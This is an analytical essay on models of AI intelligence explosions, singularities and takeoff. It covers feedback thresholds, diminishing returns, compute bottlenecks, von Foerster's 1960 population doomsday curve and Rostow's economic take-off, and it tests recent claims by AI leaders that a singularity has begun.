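Eth and Davidson's most relevant evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that compared gains in the efficiency of image-recognition software from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. Epoch's median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the efficiency with which reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.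 Eth and Davidson also derive a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general, but warn readers not to trust it much.

These studies omit some sources of progress. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after training might double *r*, and that gains in capability might double it again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. But computing power was growing quickly during the years Epoch studied, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 71 per cent as long. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stays fixed and people do not prevent it.

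The adjustments are guesses, and they matter as much as the data. For instance, halving the image-recognition figure lowers it from 1.4 to 0.7, below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson add that people might keep *r* near 1 without planning to. During the COVID pandemic, many countries imposed restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which held the disease's reproduction number close to 1 for long periods. People might likewise obstruct AI progress when it seemed too fast and encourage it when it seemed too slow. The comparison with epidemics suggests this possibility, unlike the comparison with uranium.

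### Why fast progress may not be self-amplifying

Burtsev also uses a reproduction number for AI research. He starts with how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research. He multiplies this by the share of the gain that survives testing, training and deployment, then divides by how much harder the improvement makes further research. If an improvement could raise productivity by 6 per cent, half of that gain survives, and research becomes 2 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2, or 1.5.

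If one of two identical laboratories gets a small head start, its lead shrinks over successive cycles of development when the number is below 1 and widens when it is above 1. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so steady progress on that scale is already exponential growth in ability. His threshold therefore resembles an *r* of 1 more than a *k* of 1, and he notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition.

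He argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. Doubling the research effort roughly doubles the pace of improvement, but research also gets harder twice as quickly, so the reproduction number stays the same. A large enough budget can therefore produce fast progress with a reproduction number below 1. If the number has only just passed 1, a lead widens too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary acceleration.

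The generation time of this loop is the time between an improvement and its effect on later research, and it limits how fast the loop can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, a laboratory's lead takes about ten months to double. More spending would speed this up only if it raised the reproduction number or shortened the cycle.

Amplification can end because the rate at which research gets harder can change. In Burtsev's simplest version, this rate rises as AI nears the limit of the current approach. Halving the remaining distance doubles the rate, which halves the reproduction number if the realized gain stays the same. Close enough to the limit, the reproduction number always falls below 1. A stick of dynamite explodes only once, but a new kind of architecture might move the limit and start another episode of amplification.

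Burtsev simulates how long AI takes to reach two levels of capability, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Without feedback, it reaches them after 24 and 96 years. He chose the 24-year figure to fit surveys of experts. With feedback that never reaches the threshold of 1, the times fall to 21 and 74 years. With feedback that rises slightly above 1 and drops back below it well before AI reaches the first level, they fall to 13 and 25 years. With very strong feedback, they are 4.5 years and just under 5. Burtsev does not offer these as forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. The simulations do show that crossing the threshold needn't look dramatic and that feedback below it can still shorten the time by decades.

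He also finds that laboratories, like the feedback loops described earlier, can cross the threshold together when none could alone. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.7, and each gives the other improvements that add 0.4, their joint number is 1.1. Similarly, no single layer of uranium in Fermi's pile could sustain a reaction. Someone who measured feedback only inside one company might conclude that it was too weak to cross the threshold, because they would miss what the company gained from its rivals.

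### "Explosive" growth in economics

Economists who write about AI also speak of "explosive" growth, which they often define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles in about 2.6 years, while at 3 per cent, roughly the rate of recent decades, it takes more than 23. The definition is easy to apply because it sets a numerical threshold, but it does not require a chain reaction. An economy growing exponentially at a steady 31 per cent would qualify whatever the cause. The definition also excludes some chain reactions, such as one in which machines improving machines raised growth from 3 to 29 per cent.

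World output is also a different quantity from machine intelligence, and either could grow rapidly without the other. Yudkowsky mentions a model by Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds and the economy doubles within months. That growth would be explosive by the economists' definition, even though nobody in the model is more intelligent than a human. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at the broader range of work that makes up the economy. The result could be a limited intelligence explosion with little effect on output.

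Some economists instead use "explosive" to describe the shape of a curve. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. The condition they derive is that the growth rate rises without limit, so steady growth of 31 per cent would not be explosive in that sense.

### The objection from diminishing returns

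In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier, so each takes longer. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

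Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, the chip industry's research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, and companies kept the doubling going only by spending far more. He doesn't expect AI researchers to escape this problem, because it comes from the subject they study and not from human weakness. Even a small decline in productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

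He is right that research gets harder, but *r* and Burtsev's reproduction number already allow for that, and his chip example is well above the threshold. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though they suspect both are too high. Chips did not do the research, so their progress did not speed up in this way. If they had, and twice the transistors had done twice the research, this fall in productivity would not have stopped progress from accelerating.

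Thorstad has a better argument. The hypothesis he attacks requires accelerating growth to continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and returns over a few decades are weak evidence about growth on that scale. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, because no amount of research can take fixed hardware past its physical limits. But they disagree with Thorstad about how soon this matters. They see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Thorstad considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim and wants strong evidence that it would last, not just a lack of evidence that it would stop.

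In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to recent philosophical critics by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They move from the strong version to the weak one, but unlike the forecaster who changed her meaning under criticism, they state both openly, so a critic who has refuted only the strong version can see what is left to answer.

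In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader questioned the assumption in the table above that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. The author who announced the paper gave the example of copying Ava, a talented engineer, and argued that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hired more people instead would have to accept less and less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few copies would be useful, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people.

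Extra copies also help less if people must still do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that get more AI research out of the same computers from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only humans can do. In its model, the tasks depend on one another, so extra AI work on some of them can't make up for a shortage of human work on the rest.

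### The objection from fixed computing power

AI research needs ideas and experiments, and experiments need computers. If the number of computers stays fixed, a growing population of AI researchers may have to wait to use them. Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome depends on how easily researchers can substitute thinking for computing, for instance by planning carefully to avoid wasted experiments.

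Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If research labour and computing power are equally important inputs, and labour increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, research output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and even infinite labour could only double it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, any elasticity below 1 caps research effort in this way. An explosion could then happen only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

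Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they could check how far the companies replaced staff with computing. The estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But as AI models get larger, a realistic experiment also needs more computing power. When they counted experiments close to the size of the leading models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

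Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. This works if small experiments remain informative, but not if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current system. In that case, developers will use the same efficiency gains to make that system more powerful, and the number of such experiments they can run will stay the same.

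Another reply is that researchers can learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to do this does not change the conditions for an explosion. It multiplies the number of useful experiments once, by a thousand in this example, which raises the ceiling on research effort but does not remove it. To keep raising the ceiling on fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

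## Singularity and event horizon

The word "singularity" suggests something more extreme than an explosion, a point at which ordinary description fails. People who apply it to AI borrow it from mathematics and astronomy. In mathematics, a function has a singularity where it stops having a finite value, as 1/*x* does when *x* is 0. A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that not even light can leave it, and its boundary is called the event horizon. According to Einstein's theory of general relativity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at a singularity deep inside the black hole.

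The centre of a black hole is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but the event horizon is not, because nothing becomes infinite for someone who crosses it. A forecaster who has a growth curve in mind is predicting how much of something there will be and when, while one who has the horizon in mind is claiming that people can't see past a certain point or can't come back from it.

### From von Neumann to the black hole

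In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) traces the modern term to this remark but argues that the metaphor seems to come from black holes rather than mathematics.

It is doubtful that von Neumann was referring to black holes. The name "black hole" became common only in the 1960s, while "essential singularity" was already a standard term in mathematics. An essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. In that strict sense, the term would suggest that history was about to become erratic rather than fast. But von Neumann may have meant "essential" in the everyday sense, and a remembered conversation isn't enough to tell which he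 meant.

Eden's account fits Vinge better. In a 1983 essay quoted in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Vinge predicted a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He meant that the world would pass beyond human understanding, which does not require any quantity to become infinite. In his 1993 essay, he described the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models. He also observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technological progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

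Eden finds three features in every careful account of a technological singularity: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. The accounts disagree about what accelerates, and candidates include intelligence, computing per dollar and economic output. Superintelligence would make IQ scores meaningless, much as density loses its meaning at the centre of a black hole. The discontinuity corresponds to the event horizon, because nobody can foresee what follows it.

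The comparison with IQ scores doesn't establish a discontinuity. A mind could exceed the range of every test without any sudden change in its abilities, just as an oven can heat smoothly past the highest temperature a thermometer can measure. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think this step is more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

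### When a growth equation reaches infinity

The mathematical sense is easier to make exact. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation that is common in economic models of AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is some measure of AI capability, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much the pace depends on the current level of capability. Growth is linear when *r* is 0 and exponential when *r* is 1. For values in between, it is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

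If *r* is above 1, the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. To find it, divide both sides by *A*^*r* and integrate from a starting value *A*₀:

*A*^(1 − *r*) = *A*₀^(1 − *r*) − (*r* − 1)*kt*

Because 1 − *r* is negative, the left side shrinks as *A* grows, and it reaches zero when *A* is infinite. The right side reaches zero at

*t*\* = 1 / [(*r* − 1)*kA*₀^(*r* − 1)].

Suppose *A* is 1 at the start of 2030 and is growing at 10 per cent a year, so *k* is 0.1. If *r* is 2, *t*\* is 10 years and the singularity falls at the start of 2040. If *r* is 1.5 it falls in 2050, if *r* is 1.1 it falls in 2130, and if *r* is 1 it never happens. A forecaster who doesn't know whether *r* is 1.1 or 1.5 therefore has two possible dates 80 years apart.

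This exponent differs from the *r* that Eth and Davidson estimate, although both have a threshold of 1. If twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, the exponent equals 2 minus 1/*r*. An *r* of 2 therefore corresponds to an exponent of 1.5, and an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to an exponent of 0, which means linear growth.

Growth can also be super-exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. The time *A* takes to grow by a small amount is that amount divided by *A*'s growth rate at that point. A singularity occurs only if these times, added up as *A* grows to infinity, have a finite total. They do if the growth rate is *A*², but not if it is *A* multiplied by its logarithm, which gives double-exponential growth. Ord discovered that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did much to popularize the "technological singularity", had preferred this second equation. Kurzweil found it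 hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so he thought a singularity in the mathematical sense unlikely.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real measure of capability to become infinite. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model fails before that point, and Ord suggests reading growth equations the same way. On that reading, a forecaster who calculates a singularity in 2040 has shown that the equation must fail by then, but still has to say what AI will be like when it fails.

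### Rounds that take time

Developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help improve the next one, but the equation assumes that it helps immediately. Ord illustrates this delay with the squeal of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps, one about every tenth of a second, which is the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI research, one round of feedback may take seconds if an AI system rewrites the software around it, months if developers train a new model, and decades if engineers have to replace chipmaking technology.

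If every round takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A*², the first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The values grow very quickly but are always finite, whereas the continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in a finite time.

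Ord proves that when growth happens in rounds, a singularity occurs if and only if the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit. Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Generation times that shrink towards zero may still shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, more than 12,000 of them fit into ten years, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years, so there is no singularity at any date, however much each round achieves. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding just 1 to *A* in each round would be enough to produce a singularity.

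An example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 satisfies both conditions. Suppose the researchers who double the speed of computers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years. The table compares this with a case in which no doubling can take less than 0.25 years.

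| Years from start | Speed if doubling times keep halving | Speed with a floor of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | no finite value | 512 |

An observer in the middle of the fourth year would see no difference between the columns. Any floor, however low, would remove the singularity but not the rapid growth. In this example, computers would keep getting 16 times faster every year. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade's progress each year and many of the same dangers.

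AI research may not proceed in separate rounds, since many teams work at once and their projects overlap. Ord's second model therefore treats progress as continuous, with each improvement taking effect after a delay. A fixed delay also rules out a singularity in this model. The theorem doesn't settle whether AI developers could make delays shrink fast enough to produce a singularity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely, because the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI agent that keeps redesigning its surrounding software would probably run out of improvements unless the model inside it also changed.

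Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would instead speed up while generation times fell, continue exponentially once those times reached their minimum, and level off as capability neared a limit. Measurements taken along the way could not prove that a singularity was coming. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after, growth would be speeding up, but capability would still be finite at every date if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

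### The singularity of 13 November 2026

One forecast of a singularity has already reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The curve becomes infinite late in 2026. The stated margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so naming the day, 13 November, was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday.

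The paper also gave a reason for the curve. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, and von Foerster and colleagues supposed that a larger population would cooperate more effectively and so grow faster. Their fit corresponds to an *r* of about 2.01 in the growth equation. The paper specified a quantity, a curve and a date, and its prediction differed from that of the rival theory, in which crowding slows growth.

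| Year | Formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Yearly growth the formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

The formula's population totals looked accurate for decades, but they were about 11 per cent too high for 2000 and more than three times too high for 2020. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), says that it began to fall behind around 1993. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes a growing divergence evident since the late 1970s.

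Growth rates help to explain the disagreement. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), world population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. That was faster than the formula implied at the time, so the population rose above the forecast. By the late 1970s the formula implied growth of about 2 per cent and rising, while real growth had fallen below that. The population still stayed above the forecast until the 1990s. Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the forecast failing some 15 years before the totals showed it.

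It failed because the relation between population size and growth did not last. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, attributes the earlier acceleration to medicine, sanitation and better food supplies, which let more children survive, rather than to more births. As fewer children died and contraception and city life spread, parents chose smaller families. The past data did not show this change because it had barely begun in most of the world.

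Even without it, population could not have followed the curve to the end. By late 2022 the formula required growth of 25 per cent a year. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so each would have had to bear a child every year while nobody died. Pregnancy and childhood set a minimum length for human generations, much like the minimum of 0.25 years in Solomonoff's example.

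The date was also less certain than a margin of 5.5 years suggests. Yakovenko reports that two researchers using data up to 2000 could fit singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 with modest changes to the exponent. Yakovenko's own fit, with data up to 2023, puts the singularity in 2030, but population followed the hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000. Yakovenko now predicts that population will peak at about 8.2 billion in 2030. United Nations projections put the peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so this dispute should be much easier to settle.

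#### Whether the authors meant it

Von Foerster might have denied that his forecast had failed. The paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for two thousand years, and growth has not done so. Time (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. The article called for roughly halving the birth rate, which is now slightly below half its 1960 level, though not because of the kind of worldwide control mechanism he imagined.

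The word "if" makes the claim about infinity conditional, but the paper also made firmer predictions. It concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and it said that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Its formula also gave a population figure for every year before the singularity. Readers can check those figures against the actual population without deciding whether von Foerster was joking about the singularity itself.

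### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Recent statements about AI mostly lack such numbers. In February 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Four months later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Axios reports that in 2026 both men said we are "in" the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed us in its "foothills".

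Altman's 2025 sentence does badly on the six questions for testing a metaphor. It names no quantity, gives no number or curve, and doesn't indicate whether "event horizon" stands for a limit on prediction, a point of no return, or both. It does answer "by when?", since "past" means already, but without a quantity nobody can check what had happened by June 2025. A rival who expected steady exponential progress could accept everything Altman had observed. The sentence also describes no observation that would count against it.

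If "event horizon" is replaced with a made-up word such as "blick", readers learn only that we are past something undefined. Musk's 2026 statement adds that AI is "already superhuman at many things", which someone could test if the things were named. But pocket calculators were already superhuman at arithmetic, so confirming the claim would be weak evidence of a singularity.

The phrase "in the singularity" also fits neither the mathematical nor the physical meaning well. A growth curve has no value at its singularity, so no measurement could show that we were there. In a black hole, the singularity destroys whatever reaches it. Axios describes the singularity more modestly, as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Altman may well be right by that definition, since AI systems already help with AI research. But the claim then no longer implies that anything is infinite,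 unforeseeable or irreversible.

Hassabis's word "foothills" implies a mountain. Someone in the foothills climbs gradually, can often see the peak, and can walk back down. If Altman's horizon is a point of no return, the two men disagree about whether people can still stop, though they might agree about everything AI can do today. But Hassabis may have meant only that AI progress was at an early stage, and his phrase does not indicate how far it will go or when.

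Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, defines the horizon more precisely, as the achievement of a system that can improve itself autonomously. He thinks AI has not crossed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying model. Klainerman counts these as improvements to parts of the machinery under human direction. An AI system that kept improving itself with only computers, power and data, and no continuing human help, would count against his view. His definition makes the claim testable but leaves out the irreversibility of crossing an event horizon, because people might still be able to switch such a system off.

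#### What an astronaut would notice

The metaphor is harder to test because, according to general relativity, an astronaut crossing the event horizon of a very large black hole would feel nothing special, and no experiment inside her cabin could detect the moment. At the horizon of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which has a mass of about four million suns, gravity would pull only slightly harder on her feet than on her head. Near a small black hole, the difference would be large enough to tear her apart before she reached the horizon.

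As Ord recounts, Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the horizon. Physicists took decades to understand that this singularity came from the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

Someone falling through the event horizon of a large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing it. If the same is true of AI, we could already have crossed the horizon and life would still feel normal. But life would also feel normal if the horizon were a century away or did not exist, so the normality of daily life is not evidence for or against our having crossed it.

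The astronaut can still calculate when she will cross the horizon if she knows the black hole's mass and her distance from its centre, because the horizon's radius is about three kilometres for every solar mass. She also knows that after crossing she must reach the singularity, which would take no more than about a minute in the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Nobody has a formula for locating the corresponding boundary for AI or for calculating the time left after it.

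She could also fire her engines and try to leave. People could likewise try to halt the development of more capable AI. If governments and companies agreed to stop for a year and did, the claim that we had already passed a point of no return would be false. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, since it might have been half-hearted or had too few participants. Altman could make his claim easier to judge by naming the strongest attempt to stop that he expects to fail and the date by which it would have failed.

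A black hole's horizon also limits knowledge differently from Vinge's singularity. An astronaut who has fallen in still receives light from outside and can see her surroundings, but nobody outside can see her. For Vinge, people before the transition can't foresee what comes after it. If we are already past the horizon, as Altman says, the difficulty of seeing beyond it is no longer a reason for him to be vague about what AI is doing now.

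## Takeoff, from economic history to AI

Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that we were past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started." The second claim sounds easier to check than the first, because a takeoff has a beginning, an end and a duration. In the 1960s, economists tried to find all three in the histories of industrial countries.

### Rostow's take-off

The American economic historian W. W. Rostow first defined "take-off" in 1952. *Historical growth modelling* quotes his definition, an increase in "the volume and productivity of investment" that leads to a sustained rise in real income per person. Rostow expanded the idea in a 1956 article on the "take-off into self-sustained growth". In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) assigned every society to one of five stages. A traditional society first acquires the preconditions for take-off, such as banks, transport and an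 effective national government. It then takes off, matures as modern technology spreads beyond the first few industries, and reaches an age of high mass-consumption. His chapter *The Take-Off* describes the third stage as the decisive interval in which growth becomes a society's normal condition, usually after a sharp stimulus such as a political revolution. Most economists took this interval to be two or three decades.

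Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, lists three conditions that a country had to meet:

1. Productive investment rises from about 5 per cent of national income or less to over 10 per cent.
2. One or more substantial manufacturing industries grow quickly.
3. Political and social institutions exist, or soon emerge, that let growth spread and continue.

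The arithmetic behind the first condition comes from the growth models of the time, in which an economy's growth rate equals the share of income it invests divided by the capital needed to produce one unit of yearly output. If that capital requirement is 3.5, investing 5 per cent of income gives growth of 1.4 per cent a year, and average income stays the same when the population also grows by 1.4 per cent. With the same population growth, investing 10 per cent gives growth of 2.9 per cent, so income per person rises by about 1.4 per cent a year and doubles in about 50 years. W. Arthur Lewis had also put investment at the centre. Boianovsky notes that in 1954 Lewis called a rise in the saving and investment ratio the "central fact" of development.

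Rostow also gave what he called tentative and approximate take-off dates for thirteen countries. Because he tied his metaphor to a quantity, two numbers and a set of dates, it could be refuted, unlike most growth metaphors.

### Kuznets's test

The economist Simon Kuznets, who specialized in measuring national income, thought that a stage of growth should have testable features found together only in that stage. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds. Kuznets's own list included a rise in the share of output that goes to investment, so he agreed with Rostow about the direction of change but disagreed about whether it happened within a couple of decades.

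Kuznets collected long-run estimates of investment from researchers in many countries. The table gives the figures Deaver reports for the seven countries where they could be compared with Rostow's dates.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1783–1802 | 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800, 10% only in the 1860s |
| United States | 1843–60 | No figures before 1869 |
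| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in 1851–60, 11.6% in 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, below 10% until after a world war |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Rose much as Rostow expected |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–30, 11.5% in 1945–54 |

Only Canada fits Rostow's pattern. Sweden's investment share took about seventy years to rise by as much as Rostow required in two decades. Argentina's was already above the level he set for the end of take-off a generation before he dated its start. Germany's rose during the take-off, but it was already at 8.4 per cent when the figures begin.

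Britain is a more interesting case than it looks. Suppose the share had stayed at 5 per cent until 1783 and then climbed steadily to 10 per cent by 1802, exactly as Rostow described. The average for 1770–1800 would have been about 6.3 per cent, which is close to the actual estimate of 6.5. An average over thirty years can hide a rise that takes twenty. The evidence against Rostow is in the later figures, because a share that reached 10 per cent in 1802 and stayed there could not have been lower for most of the next sixty years. (The estimates before 1800 cover only England and Wales, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.)

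Kuznets concluded that the evidence did not support Rostow's account of the take-off, though he called that evidence "not conclusive". Figures were missing for some of the take-offs, and the earliest figures were the least reliable. He also doubted that the stage was distinctive, since much of what Rostow attributed to the take-off had already happened during the preconditions. Among other critics, the historian J. H. van Stuijvenberg found no essential difference between the take-off and the drive to maturity that followed it.

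### Rostow's reply

Rostow thought his critics had misread the investment condition as a cause. In the autobiographical chapter *Walt Whitman Rostow*, he explains that growth begins in a few leading industries that adopt new technology. Those industries pay incomes to people who reinvest them, and they create demand for other products and for towns. The rise in total investment is therefore "at least as much the result" of earlier growth as its cause. He writes that if he made the argument again, he would say so at the start.

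This is a fair account of his theory, since fast-growing industries were always one of the three conditions. But Rostow required all three, and where investment didn't rise on time, its condition wasn't met, whether the rise was supposed to be a cause or an effect. The economist Albert Fishlow thought that Rostow had two theories, one about industries and one about national totals, and moved between them without saying how they were connected. Robert Solow asked Rostow for the rules of behaviour, parameters and initial conditions of a take-off. Rostow answered that, in one sense, the problem might not be soluble, because growth also depends on politics and on whether a society produces people who want to start new kinds of business.

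Rostow's second reply was that Kuznets had changed his mind. In *Reflections on the Debate as of 1990*, Rostow points to a 1971 book in which Kuznets decided that the start of modern growth could be dated, and gave dates for eight countries. Rostow calls these dates "quite consistent" with his own. If they are, he was right that something began at about those times. But agreement on the starting dates doesn't show that investment doubled within twenty years, because a process with a datable beginning can still take a century.

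### From human level to superintelligence

Writers on AI took over the word without the investment ratio. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. It is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expresses the speed as a ratio:

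rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little. If optimization power is 10 and recalcitrance is 5, intelligence rises by 2 units a year. Doubling optimization power or halving recalcitrance would raise that to 4 units a year.

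The ratio becomes more informative after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose that from then on optimization power is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic. People who disagree about takeoff can use the ratio to tell whether they disagree about effort or about difficulty.

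It can't give them a date, though, because nobody has a unit for either quantity. The endpoints are also loosely defined. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" both for a mind that greatly exceeds individual humans in nearly every field and, in its strong form, for one that vastly exceeds humanity combined, so a takeoff could reach the first quickly and still take a long time to reach the second.

### One project or the whole world

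The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was partly about speed, but they disagreed about it less than the debate's reputation suggests. According to AISafety.info, both expect very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky argued that it would be sudden and local, with a single AI system improving itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected it to be more gradual and to involve many firms across the world.

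Much of their disagreement was about where intelligence comes from. Yudkowsky put most weight on the basic design of a mind, so he thought one team with the right insight might overtake the rest of the world. Hanson put more weight on accumulating many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms buy, sell and copy. On his view, a team that tried to make everything itself would fall behind teams that traded. Human evolution favours Yudkowsky's view, because small changes in our ancestors' brains were followed by enormous changes in what they could do. The spread of farming and industry favours Hanson's, because no single farm or factory took over the world.

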